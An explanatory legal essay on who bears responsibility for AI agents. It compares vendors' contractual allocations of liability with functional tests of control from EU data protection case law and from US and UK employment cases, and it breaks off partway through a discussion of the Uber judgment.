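# Assigning responsibility for AI agents by practical control rather than contractual labels

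## AI agents, the parties behind them, and what their contracts settle

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, with limited human approval. While a chatbot might answer a question about a refund, an agent can look up the order, apply the returns policy and send the money. Businesses use agents to deal with customers, run marketing campaigns and move records between systems, and individuals use them to shop, book and manage files. Because an agent acts directly on outside systems, its mistakes can harm people who never chose to use it.

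An AI agent usually involves several companies, and the contracts among them allocate responsibility for what it does, often in favour of the company that drafted them. In other fields, chiefly data protection and employment, courts and regulators have long looked past such terms to who made the decisions in practice, who could have intervened, and who depended on whom. Lawyers and policymakers now have to work out whether that approach should also apply to AI agents.

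Researchers do not agree on a definition of "agent", so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set its own conditions for inclusion. A product had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broad goal, be able to change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions. The index documented 30 widely used products: 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 systems for automating business tasks. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the model families of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so an agent with one company's brand often runs on another company's model.

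### One run of an agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The shop is the user, the business or person that puts the agent to work (the EU AI Act's term for a user acting professionally is "deployer"). An employee opens an account with a platform operator, the company that turns a model into a working agent by adding instructions, tools, permissions and an interface. She enters the goal, uploads the returns policy, and connects the agent to the shop's order system, email and payment service.

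A customer then writes in about a broken kettle. The platform's software, which engineers call a harness, combines her message, the shop's goal, the policy, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one block of text. It sends this text to the model developer, the company that trains the underlying AI model and usually hosts and updates it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines a harness to include "the loop, tools, context management, and guardrails" around a model.

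The model returns only text. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, sets out this exchange stage by stage and describes the model's replies as "stateless text transactions". The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the context each time. The model also does not operate any outside system itself. Its first reply might be an instruction to look up the order, which the harness either carries out or first asks someone at the shop to approve. The tool provider, here the firm that runs the order system, applies its own access controls and returns a result. The harness adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step. This loop may repeat many times before the payment service issues a refund or the customer receives an email refusing one.

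Agent software keeps logs as it runs. The AI Agent Index's entry on *Zapier Agents*, a product of the automation company Zapier, lists an activity log, a history of past runs and a control that lets the user pause or stop the agent at any time. These logs do not always reach the person who needs them. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, their report on a workshop of thirty specialists, that a supervisor may see only the final output when the event that mattered was an earlier tool call, and that a different company may control the logs.

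Suppose the agent refuses a refund that the law requires. The shop may have uploaded an old policy. The harness may have cut the policy short to fit it into the text it sends to the model. Perhaps the model miscounted the days since delivery, or the order system supplied the wrong date. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* states that an agent's behaviour depends on four layers together: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which they run. Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in directing attention to the other three layers, but the refund example supports the claim. Any of four parties could have caused the wrong email, and two of them could have caused it jointly.

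The roles do not correspond one-to-one with companies. OpenAI trains models and runs ChatGPT, with its agent features, so it is both model developer and platform operator. Zoho, a business software company, processes its customers' material with its own models and sometimes with those of outside AI providers. A shop that writes long instructions for an agent and connects its own tools does part of the platform operator's work. A cloud host may also be involved. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cover customers who reach its Claude models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. The cloud company hosts and manages the service, and Anthropic ordinarily has no access to those customers' inputs or outputs.

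### What the terms of service provide

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms make the customer mainly responsible for an agent's conduct. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, users of its agentic features are "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf", where "they" are the agents. Users must also provide oversight suited to the task and are responsible for any purchases the agent makes. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all "Actions", defined as things the software does on their behalf, such as manipulating other software. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses building on its models, leave customers to judge whether outputs suit their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate".

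Platform operators place at least as much responsibility on the customer. Under Zoho's *Zia Agents* terms, which govern a service for building agents, the customer is "solely responsible" for "how AI Agents act once deployed", including the consequences. Zapier's *Enterprise Agreement* (2026) has a similar effect, though less obviously. It makes the customer solely responsible for "any actions triggered by Customer Content", and its definition of customer content includes the output of Zapier's own AI features. Under this wording, the customer is responsible even when the model produces a mistaken instruction and the platform carries it out.

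A contract may also include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's liability to someone else, and a liability cap, which limits what one party can recover from the other.

| Terms | Company indemnifies customer for | Customer indemnifies company for | Limit on company's liability to customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial | Intellectual property claims over paid use and outputs | Claims related to the customer's inputs, or to use that breaks certain rules | Fees for the previous 12 months |
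| Anthropic, consumer | No indemnity in the liability clause | Any use of the services or Actions, among other things | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| Zoho, agent terms | No indemnity | Any actions, outputs or behaviour of the customer's agents | Disclaims liability for agents' behaviour as far as the law permits |
| Zapier, enterprise | Claims that the service infringes US intellectual property | Customer content, or use that breaches the agreement | Fees for the previous 12 months |

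The companies' promises to their customers are narrow. Anthropic and Zapier will indemnify a business customer accused of copyright infringement, but that promise does not cover a customer whose agent deleted a supplier's records or refused lawful refunds. The contracts also set low caps on liability. If the shop pays Zapier $500 a month and a faulty run costs it $80,000, it can recover at most $6,000, and nothing for lost profits. For trial products, Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less, and gives no indemnity.

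The customer's indemnities vary more. Under Zoho's terms, the customer's indemnity covers anything the agent does. The one in Anthropic's commercial terms is narrower. A customer that followed every rule would owe nothing under it unless the claim related to the customer's inputs, though that wording is loose enough to be disputed. Anthropic's commercial terms and the Zapier agreement both exclude indemnities from the liability cap. The exclusion applies to both parties, but it favours the company wherever the customer's indemnity covers more kinds of claim than the company's does.

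Practitioners disagree about whether such terms make sense. Olga Mack, a former general counsel writing in the legal news site Above the Law, objects to clauses that make the customer responsible for "all outputs". These clauses presuppose that the customer can control and observe the system, but in her experience control is split between provider and customer, and what each can see is left undefined. Burgess defends something closer to the companies' position. He argues from a theory of causation, not from any statute or case, that each recipient in a chain is free to refuse what it receives, so responsibility passes downstream to the agent's owner and finally to the person who chose to use it. His argument works best where the recipient can inspect what arrives, but the shop in the refund example may see nothing until the email has been sent.

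Large customers can negotiate better terms than the ones a vendor publishes. In a 2026 post on liability for agents, the law firm FKKS advises that businesses can ask vendors to indemnify them for unauthorised autonomous conduct. Smaller customers have less room to negotiate. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief on agents and liability from the policy institute Interface, attributes the burden on downstream businesses partly to unequal power in contract negotiations.

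### What a contract can settle, and for whom

OpenAI's terms for people who build customised versions of ChatGPT make the builder solely responsible for the configuration and the resulting output "as between you and OpenAI". Such clauses ordinarily apply only between the parties to the contract. Two companies can agree which of them will absorb a loss, and a court will generally enforce that agreement, but it cannot remove the rights of someone who never signed it.

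The customer with the broken kettle is an outsider, meaning someone who is affected by the agent but is not a party to any of the contracts behind it. She has a contract of sale with the shop, but she never accepted the platform's disclaimer or the model developer's cap. She usually cannot use those contracts to her advantage either. Zapier's agreement, for example, creates no rights for third parties. Her claim therefore depends on the general law. FKKS makes the same point about regulators and adds that courts may scrutinise a disclaimer by a party that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

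The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) treats a business as responsible for its AI agent just as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or provides the agent. In one of its examples, an agent overlooks a shop's extended returns period. The shop could not avoid responsibility by pointing to a contract that assigns it to another party. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the consumers affected. The guidance covers only the business that deals with the consumer and leaves open whether the platform operator or model developer might also be responsible.

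"Who is responsible?" therefore runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Who must comply with a rule, and face the regulator or prosecutor after a breach?
- Who must compensate the outsider?
- Who bears the cost in the end, once the parties have settled accounts among themselves?

British law on self-driving vehicles separates the questions of who answers for an offence, who compensates the victim and who finally bears the cost. As Interface describes the scheme, when a car is driving itself, the manufacturer or software developer answers for offences arising from the way it drives, and the person in the driver's seat does not. An insurer compensates an injured pedestrian before the companies settle who was at fault, and can then reclaim the money from the party best placed to have prevented the crash. Terms of service for AI agents bear mainly on the last question,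 though wording such as "solely responsible" or "at your own risk" can suggest that they settle all three.

### Labels and functional tests

A contractual label is a contract term that names a party's role, such as "processor" or "independent contractor", or states who is responsible, such as "Customer is solely responsible". A functional test is a legal test that assigns a role based on what a party actually does or can do, whatever the contract calls the party.

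In an example from English housing law, a landlord named Roger Street let two rooms to Wendy Mountford for £37 a week in 1983. The document was headed as a licence, which is a mere permission to occupy, and she signed a statement that it gave her no tenancy protected by the Rent Acts. The House of Lords held in 1985 that she was nonetheless a tenant, because she had exclusive possession of the rooms, for a term, at a rent. Lord Templeman compared the landlord to a man who makes a five-pronged digging tool and insists that it is a spade when it is a fork. The rule exists to stop landlords from escaping Parliament's limits on rent by choosing a different heading.

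A functional test can agree with the contractual label. Under such a test, the shop might well be responsible for the refund agent because it chose the task and supplied the returns policy, though the result would depend largely on which technical powers count as control. The test also leaves the rest of the contract in force. If a court held the platform operator liable to the customer, the operator would pay her and could then claim under any indemnity the shop had given, so the shop might still bear the loss.

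## Purposes and means: how data protection law finds joint controllers

EU data protection law has one of the most developed functional tests for deciding which of several organisations is responsible for a shared computer system. The test applies directly to many AI agents because they process personal data. An agent that handles refunds, for example, reads customers' names, addresses and complaints. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, places most of its duties on the controller, defined as whoever "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. The purposes are why the data is processed, and the means are how. A processor is whoever processes personal data on a controller's behalf. "Processing" covers almost any operation on the data, including collection, storage, consultation, disclosure and erasure.

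A controller needs a lawful ground for using the data, must inform the people concerned, and must be able to prove that it complies. A processor has lighter duties, chiefly to follow the controller's instructions and keep the data secure. A software supplier therefore has good reason to call itself a processor.

### What a contract can prove

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a controller and its processor to have a contract that binds the processor to the controller's documented instructions. But under Article 28(10), a processor that breaches the regulation by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. Suppose the platform operator behind the refund agent signs as the shop's processor, then uses customers' complaints to develop its own product. It becomes a controller for the product development and needs its own lawful ground, though it may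 remain a processor for the refunds. The law firm Bird & Bird likewise concludes, in *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors*, that a company that uses the data for its own purposes is a controller whatever the agreement states.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, interprets these rules in its *Guidelines 07/2020* (2021), which describe controller and processor as functional roles. Contract terms can help to identify the controller, but they "are not decisive in all circumstances". A contract is useful evidence when it records a real power. For example, a clause that lets the shop choose which customer records the agent may open helps to show that the shop decides, provided the shop can in fact change that setting. Such a clause is much stronger evidence than one that merely calls the shop "the controller".

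The Board distinguishes essential means, which only a controller may decide, from non-essential means, which a controller can leave to a processor. According to Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board Publishes Guidelines on the Concepts of Controller*, the Board's examples of essential means are which data to process, whose data to process, for how long, and who may have access. Its examples of non-essential means are the choice of hardware or software and the security measures. A platform operator that picks the database for the refund agent can therefore stay a processor, but if it decides for itself to keep every complaint for five years, it is making a decision reserved for a controller.

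This distinction is hardest to apply to standard software, where the supplier has already set the retention period and who has access, and the customer can only accept or decline. During the consultation on the draft guidelines, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) asked the Board to better distinguish essential from non-essential means. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, four academics (McAuley, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) asked it to clarify how technology providers influence purposes and means, especially where there is a clear imbalance of power. Despite their different interests, both groups had noticed that suppliers can decide a great deal through design before a customer is involved.

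Often more than one party decides the purposes and means of processing. Under Article 26, controllers who determine these jointly are joint controllers. They must agree openly on who will perform which duties and make the essence of that arrangement available to the people whose data they process. Whatever the arrangement says, those people can exercise their rights under the regulation against any of the controllers.

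According to the European Data Protection Board, joint controllers may take a common decision or "converging decisions". Decisions converge when they complement each other, are necessary for the processing to take place, and have a tangible effect on its purposes and means. An important sign is that the processing would be impossible without both parties, because their contributions are inseparable. Each party must help determine both the purposes and the means, so companies are not joint controllers merely because they are part of the same chain.

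Six judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, show how far these words reach. The first three applied the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but its definition of a controller was almost identical, and the Court has carried the reasoning over. Four rules emerge from the judgments:

- A party can be a controller without having access to the data.
- Joint control does not depend on a formal agreement or written instructions.
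- Joint responsibility need not be equal responsibility.
- Each party is responsible only for the operations whose purposes and means it helps to determine.

### Influence without access to the data

In 2011 the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein ordered an education company, Wirtschaftsakademie, to deactivate its Facebook page. Facebook was placing cookies on the page's visitors' devices. Each cookie held a unique code and stayed active for two years, and the authority found that neither company had told visitors about the cookies. Wirtschaftsakademie replied that the authority should pursue Facebook. It said it had not commissioned the processing, could not influence it, and received only anonymous statistics from a free tool with non-negotiable terms.

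In 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Wirtschaftsakademie, which ran a fan page on Facebook, was jointly responsible with Facebook for processing visitors' data. According to the Court's press release, *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), the company influenced the processing through the parameters it could set. An administrator could ask for statistics on visitors' age, sex, occupation, purchases and location, and so request that Facebook process their data for the administrator's own marketing. Relying on someone else's platform did not excuse the company from data protection law. Merely using a social network does not make a person a controller, but Wirtschaftsakademie's page allowed Facebook to place cookies on other people's devices, including those of people with no Facebook account.

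Wirtschaftsakademie's influence was modest. It chose from options that Facebook had set and could have changed at any time. The Court still counted this influence, explaining that joint responsibility gives visitors more complete protection. It accepted that Facebook primarily determined the purposes and means, and it held Wirtschaftsakademie responsible as well without releasing Facebook.

Five weeks later the Court decided a case in which a religious community denied responsibility for data its members had collected. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes during door-to-door preaching, recording the names, addresses and beliefs of people they met so that they could prepare for later visits. The members decided what to write down and what to do with the notes. The community claimed that only the members had access to them, and the Finnish court asked whether the community could be a controller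 without having given written instructions.

In *Jehovan todistajat*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a joint controller with its members who preached. The community organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, and allocated areas among the preachers. It knew in general terms that they collected data, which served its aim of spreading the faith. Its congregations also used some of the data to list people who wanted no more visits. The Court concluded that a person who exerts influence over the processing "for his own purposes", and thereby takes part in determining its purposes and means, may be a controller, a formula it has repeated since. It left the Finnish court to verify the facts, and it did not hold the community and its members equally responsible.

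The two cases extend responsibility in opposite directions. A court held Wirtschaftsakademie, a small customer, jointly responsible with the large company whose system it used, and held the religious community, an organiser, jointly responsible with the individuals who did the work. This functional test can therefore make a supplier or a user responsible, and it does not systematically favour either.

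### Joint control without an agreement

The Court returned to the question of formalities in December 2023, in a case about Lithuania's National Public Health Centre (NVSC). In March 2020 the centre told a company, ITSS, that it had been selected to create an app for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. The company released the app in April, and the app collected personal data from several thousand people before it went offline in May. The centre lacked the funds to buy the app and abandoned the purchase. Lithuania's data protection inspectorate nevertheless treated the two as joint controllers and fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000.

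The Court rejected the centre's argument that it could not control an app it had neither bought nor released. The centre had commissioned the app to serve its own public health aims, had foreseen that the app would process personal data for them, and had helped set parameters such as the questions users would answer. It could be a controller even though it had processed no data itself and had not expressly agreed to any particular operation. Joint control also did not depend on an agreement between the centre and the company. Article 26 requires joint controllers to make an arrangement, so those without one have breached that duty but are still joint controllers.

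The NVSC judgment also limits who counts as a controller in two ways. The centre would not have been a controller if, before the app's release, it had expressly objected to both the release and the processing. The app's privacy policy, which named the centre as a controller, counted against it only if the centre had expressly or tacitly agreed to be named. A company cannot change who is responsible by choosing whom to name in its privacy policy.

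### Responsibility for one stage at a time

If selecting statistics from a menu can make a business a controller, the business needs to know what it is then responsible for. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fashion ID* (2019) judgment gives the clearest answer. Fashion ID, an online clothing retailer, had embedded Facebook's "Like" button on its website. When a visitor opened a page, the button caused her browser to send personal data to Facebook, whether or not she clicked it, had a Facebook account or knew about the transfer. A German consumer association sued the retailer.

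The Court found that Fashion ID had a "decisive influence" over the collection and transmission of data to Facebook, even though it could not influence what Facebook then did with the data. The retailer had embedded the button knowing that it collected and transmitted data, and the transmission would not have occurred without it. Fashion ID also had its own purpose, because the button made its goods more visible on Facebook. Facebook obtained data that it could use commercially, so the operation served both companies' economic interests.

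The Court then divided the processing into stages. Fashion ID was a joint controller of the collection and transmission of visitors' data, because it helped to determine the purposes and means of those operations, but it was not a controller of anything Facebook did afterwards. Its duties covered only the same two operations. It had to inform visitors about them and, because visitors reached its website first, obtain any necessary consent. If the companies relied on a "legitimate interest" as their lawful ground, each needed one of its own.

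In 2024 the Court applied the same limit to an organisation that wrote rules for others. IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, had created a standard for recording whether website visitors consent to targeted advertising. When a visitor chooses her preferences in a pop-up window, software encodes them in a string of characters, which the website can share with advertising companies. IAB Europe's rules specified how members should store and share the string, and IAB Europe could suspend members that broke them.

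The Court held that IAB Europe could be a joint controller of the recording of preferences in the string, even without direct access to the data. Its rules bound participants and served its own aim of promoting the sale of advertising space. But the association was not automatically responsible when websites and advertisers later used those preferences to target people. Someone would have to show that it had also influenced the purposes and means of that later use.

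Dividing the processing into stages explains much of what the Court means when it repeats that joint responsibility need not be equal. The parties may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, so a court must assess each one's level of responsibility in all the relevant circumstances. The principle can increase a smaller party's share as well as reduce it. In *Fashion ID* the Court thought the retailer's responsibility "even greater" towards visitors who had no Facebook account, because merely opening its website started the processing. The Court has not provided a scale for weighing these circumstances. After the Wirtschaftsakademie judgment, Bird & Bird's *What is next after the ECJ ruling on "Joint Control"* found it unclear what exactly the Court meant by unequal responsibility. (Compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR follows rules of its own.)

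### Bobek's objection

Before the Court decided Fashion ID, its advocate general, Michal Bobek, gave an independent opinion arguing that earlier judgments had set the threshold for joint control too low (Bobek, 2018, *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek*). If making the processing possible is enough, he argued, then an internet provider or an electricity supplier might also be a controller. He warned that making everyone responsible would leave no one responsible in practice, because the party with actual control could hide behind the others. He also objected to imposing duties on people who could not perform them. A retailer cannot tell its visitors what Facebook does with their data if Facebook has not told the retailer. Internet Policy Review's *Data subjects as data controllers* takes up his criticism and warns of the limitations of an "everyone is a controller" approach.

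Bobek wanted the Court to keep joint control but proposed that it examine each operation separately, and the Court adopted that solution. Because he both raised the objection and proposed this limit on responsibility, it is reasonable to ask how much of the objection the limit answers.

Assessing control stage by stage avoids imposing duties that a company cannot fulfil. Fashion ID had to describe only the collection and transmission it had set in motion, which it could do without knowing anything about Facebook's advertising systems. Facebook also cannot shift responsibility to Fashion ID for the later stages, where only Facebook, of the two companies, qualifies as a controller. The requirement of a purpose excludes the electricity company before any question of stages arises. The electricity company gains nothing from the cookies in particular and has no say in what data they collect, whereas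 Fashion ID knew what the button did and wanted the publicity.

The limit does not rank parties that share a stage, and a regulator may choose the one that is easiest to reach. In 2019 Germany's Federal Administrative Court accepted that the Schleswig-Holstein authority could proceed against Wirtschaftsakademie for the sake of quick and effective enforcement, even though Facebook ran the system. That decision gives some support to Bobek's fear. But joint responsibility also gave Facebook's customers a reason to demand better terms, and Facebook a reason to offer them. Three months after the 2018 judgment, Facebook issued an addendum to its terms in which it accepted primary responsibility for processing the page statistics, though German regulators considered the addendum inadequate.

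The limit also works only where someone can separate the operations. This was easy with the Like button, because the data left a visitor's browser for Facebook's servers at an identifiable moment. When the refund agent runs, the customer's message passes between companies repeatedly, and the text that one company adds affects what the next company's system does with it. Spanish and British regulators have begun to address this in guidance on AI agents. Nothing in the judgments suggests that hard-to-separate stages fall outside the test, but a court would have to find the boundaries between them before it could limit anyone's responsibility to particular stages.

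### Russmedia: a platform's own terms as evidence

The most demanding of the six judgments concerned a false advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian online marketplace owned by Russmedia. On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person posted the advertisement, which presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number without her consent. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it and kept it online. A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000, according to *Data protection* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A higher court reversed the award, finding that Russmedia merely hosted what its users posted. She appealed, and the Romanian judges asked the Court of Justice how data protection law applied.

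In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the marketplace Russmedia and an anonymous advertiser were joint controllers, although Russmedia had not written the advertisement and did not share the advertiser's purpose. The Court addressed purposes first and then means, according to the summary in its *Monthly Case-Law Digest* (2026).

To assess the purposes, the Court looked at Russmedia's terms of use, which allowed the company to use, copy, alter, translate and distribute what users posted, pass it to partners, and remove it at any time without a valid reason. A company that only provided a service to advertisers would not need such wide rights over their material. The Court concluded that Russmedia published the personal data at least partly for its own advertising and commercial purposes. To assess the means, it relied on Russmedia's power to determine how advertisements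 appeared, how long they stayed up, and under which headings. The terms were also relevant here because they reserved the right to distribute or remove the information. Russmedia had also allowed anonymous posting, which made it easier to publish someone's data without their consent.

The Court's summary gives no instance of Russmedia altering this advertisement or passing it to a partner, but the rights Russmedia had reserved were enough to support the inference about its purposes. A company typically takes a broad licence over content to protect its freedom of action, and disclaims responsibility for that content elsewhere in its terms. Under a functional test, the licence is evidence of what the company can do, and the disclaimer has little weight against a third party. Lawyers who draft terms for AI agents face the same problem whenever they reserve a power over customers' data and assign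 the responsibility to the customer.

Reserving fewer rights in its terms might not stop a platform from being a controller. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* describes Russmedia's terms as "rather standard" and doubts that amending them would be sufficient, given the Court's other arguments. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that many other services have similarly broad terms, allow anonymous posts and earn advertising revenue from what users publish. She finds it unclear how many of these features a service must have to be a controller, although the Court seems to list them as alternatives. If any one of them is enough, most platforms would still be controllers after rewriting their licences.

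A marketplace in Russmedia's position must do more than remove advertisements on request. It must design its service to identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, before it publishes them. It must also check whether the advertiser is the person in the advertisement. If not, it must refuse publication unless the advertiser can show that the person has explicitly consented or that another exception applies. It must take security measures to prevent unlawful copying to other websites. If it breaches these duties, it cannot rely on the EU law exemption for companies that host other people's content.

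These duties are in tension with the limit from Fashion ID. The advocate general in Russmedia, Maciej Szpunar, had considered the marketplace a controller of its advertisers' account details but only a processor of the personal data inside their advertisements. The Court treated publication as a single operation that the marketplace and the advertiser controlled together. The duty to prevent copying also relates to what other websites do later, and Fashion ID had excluded later operations. The two judgments can be reconciled, because the duty concerns the security of Russmedia's own publication and does not make it a controller of the copies. Woods notes that the duty is not strict liability, since the platform has to prevent copying only as far as it can. Even so, responsibility for one stage now includes precautions against a foreseeable next stage.

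Critics have focused on the burden on platforms. Verfassungsblog (2025) calls the ruling controversial because a platform could be liable even if it had complied with its duty to take down content on notice. The law firm Orrick, in *Are Operators of Online Marketplaces Responsible for User Content Under the GDPR?* (2025), expects that platforms may need burdensome technical and organisational measures. The duty to check applies only to sensitive data, but a platform may have to scan every advertisement to find it. EU law prohibits general obligations to monitor users' content. The Court stated that these checks do not amount to general monitoring but, as Woods points out, it did not explain why.

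The burden will depend on how far later courts extend the ruling. A commentary on LexBlog urges caution, because the case involved a severe breach of privacy and sensitive data. The Court tied the measures to the risk, which was high where a site let strangers post such material anonymously and the operator knew or should have known this happened. Woods sees the judgment as a development of Fashion ID and thinks its reasoning could cover ordinary posts as well as advertisements. Platforms that must verify who is posting would then find it difficult to let anyone remain anonymous, including users who have done nothing wrong.

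## Economic dependence: when employment law disregards the contract

Data protection law is concerned with influence over a decision. Employment law considers both who is in control and how far the person doing the work depends on the business that pays for it. This determines who labour statutes protect. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 entitles employees to a minimum wage and overtime pay and requires employers to keep records of their work. It does not cover people in business for themselves. UK law recognises three groups. Employees have the most rights, including protection against unfair dismissal, and people who run their own businesses have the fewest. Between them are "workers", who are self-employed but provide their services as part of someone else's business. They are entitled to the minimum wage and paid leave.

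A business can therefore save money by using contractors. It avoids overtime and holiday pay, and often payroll taxes, and it can stop offering work without dismissing anyone. Many contractors are genuine, such as a plumber who serves forty households and sets her own prices. But the business usually writes the contract, and it can write "independent contractor" into it whatever the work is like. Autoclenz, a British car-cleaning company, stated in its standard documents that it aimed to protect itself against claims for income tax and national insurance, and it required each cleaner to indemnify it against them.

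### Meat boners and home knitters

In 1942 the Kaiser Packing Company, which ran a slaughterhouse in Kansas City, needed boned beef to supply the US Army, so it hired an experienced boner named Reed to assemble a crew. Under the contract, Kaiser would pay Reed for each hundredweight of boned beef, and the other boners would be his employees, under his complete control. Reed left the following February, and the arrangement passed to one of his crew and later to others. The boners generally split the money equally. They owned their hooks, knives and aprons, and Kaiser never tried to set their hours.

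In *Rutherford Food Corp. v. McComb* (1947), the federal official who enforced the Fair Labor Standards Act sued over unpaid overtime and missing records for meat boners at a slaughterhouse. The trial judge thought the boners were independent contractors and noted that such contracts were common in the trade. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they were employees of the slaughterhouse. Calling a worker an independent contractor does not remove the Act's protection when the work follows the usual path of an employee.

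The Court based this result on how the plant operated. Boning was one job on a production line. Carcasses arrived on an overhead rail, the boners cut the meat from the bones, and Kaiser's own employees took the barrels away to be weighed. When one crew leader left, the next took over on much the same terms, and the crew had no organisation that could move as a unit to another slaughterhouse. Kaiser's manager walked through many times a day and complained about meat left on the bones. The boners earned more if they worked efficiently, but the Court considered this closer to piecework than to the business of a typical contractor, whose success depends on initiative, judgment or foresight.

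Some facts favoured Kaiser, notably the tools and the hours. The Court's answer was that status depends on "the circumstances of the whole activity", so no single fact could settle it. The Court also accepted that a genuine contractor may be solely responsible for the wages of its own staff. (Whether a second business can be an employer alongside the first is a question for the law of joint employment.)

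Fourteen years later the Court heard a case about workers who were part-owners of the business. Whitaker House was a cooperative in Maine with about 200 members, who knitted, crocheted and embroidered at home. To join, a woman copied a sample, submitted her copy for approval and paid $3. The cooperative paid members for each dozen items and called the money an "advance allowance" on their share of any surplus, but it had never distributed a surplus. Its bylaws prohibited members from supplying similar goods to others, though a meeting without a quorum had purported to remove that rule.

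In *Goldberg v. Whitaker House Cooperative, Inc.* (1961), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the cooperative was lawfully organised and still held that its members were employees. A person can own part of a business and also work for it. Management decided what the members made, fixed their rates and could expel them for poor work, and the members did not sell their knitting for whatever price they could get. The majority tested employment by "economic reality" rather than "technical concepts", a contrast it drew from Rutherford and another 1947 case. Three justices dissented, accepting the trial judge's finding that this was a true cooperative and stressing that each member worked at home "when and as she chose".

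Courts use the economic reality test to decide whether a worker depends on a business for work or is in business for themselves. They usually consider about half a dozen factors as evidence.

| Factor | What it is evidence of | The meat boners |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the work | Whether the worker or the business runs the job | The manager checked their cutting many times a day |
| Opportunity for profit or loss | Whether the worker's decisions, as well as effort, affect earnings | Efficient work earned more, as with piecework |
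| Investment | Whether the worker has put capital into a business of their own | They owned hand tools, and Kaiser supplied the premises and equipment |
| Permanence | Whether the worker moves between customers or stays with one business | The crew did not move between slaughterhouses as a unit |
| Skill and initiative | Whether the worker can sell a specialised service independently | They were skilled but did one job on a production line |
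| Integration | Whether the work is part of what the business itself produces | Boning was one step in producing boneless beef |

A federal appeals court explained in 1976, in *Usery v. Pilgrim Equipment Company Inc*, that the factors are aids to deciding whether the worker is dependent, so courts do not simply count how many point each way. A hospital surgeon, for example, is highly skilled but may still be an employee, because skill suggests independence only if the worker uses it to run a business.

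### Autoclenz: terms that nobody expected to use

Twenty people who cleaned cars for Autoclenz claimed the minimum wage and paid leave. The company's 2007 contracts called them subcontractors, allowed them to send substitutes and refuse work, and did not oblige Autoclenz to offer them any. These terms seemed to rule out employment, because English law requires an employee to do the work personally and each side to owe the other some continuing obligation.

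The site manager's evidence contradicted the documents. He accepted that the work could not have been done unless the cleaners turned up reliably, and he required them to tell him in advance if they were unavailable. Autoclenz also set the rates of pay, changed them without the cleaners' agreement and prepared the invoices that the cleaners nominally sent to it.

English courts normally hold people to a contract they have signed. One exception is a sham, which requires both sides to have intended the document to mislead others. In *Autoclenz Limited v Belcher and others* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the cleaners were employees, although the sham exception would not have helped them because they had no part in drafting the terms. Lord Clarke held that the usual approach was too narrow for employment, where the business can often dictate what the other side signs. He said a tribunal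 should ask what the parties really agreed, allow for their unequal bargaining power, and treat the written document as only part of the evidence. He also endorsed an earlier judge's warning that "armies of lawyers" would insert substitution clauses as a matter of form.

The judgment has two limits. A right that nobody has used can still be genuine, provided the parties could realistically have expected someone to use it. Lord Clarke also left the rules for ordinary commercial contracts unchanged, which makes it harder to apply his approach to agreements between companies.

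### Uber: starting from the statute

Uber's contracts were a harder problem because the company could argue that they matched actual practice. According to the contracts, Uber was a booking agent and each driver contracted directly with the passenger. Uber argued that a tribunal could depart from written terms only if the parties' conduct contradicted them, and one of the three Court of Appeal judges agreed.

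The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021). Lord Leggatt reasoned that the drivers were claiming the minimum wage and paid leave, which were rights created by Parliament rather than by their contracts with Uber. The court therefore had to start by interpreting the statute instead of the contract. Parliament passed these laws because businesses can often dictate terms to the people who work for them. If the written terms came first, Uber could decide for itself whether the law applied to its drivers.

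The statutes also void any term meant to exclude their protection. Lord Leggatt applied this rule to clauses in which drivers acknowledged that Uber did not direct or control them. Such a clause had the same purpose as one in which a driver agreed not to be paid the minimum wage. The rest of the contract could still be evidence of what the parties had agreed.

The court could have decided the case more narrowly. The Uber company that held the London operator's licence had no written agreement with the drivers, and nothing showed that they had appointed it as their agent. Lord Leggatt thought this alone would defeat Uber's case, but he addressed the wider question because of its importance. He then emphasised five features of Uber's control:

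- Uber set the fares and its own fee, and it could refund a passenger at the driver's expense.
- It dictated the terms on which drivers worked and carried passengers.
- It limited their choice of trips. Drivers learned the destination only at pick-up. Those who refused too many requests received warnings, and the app could then log them off for ten minutes.
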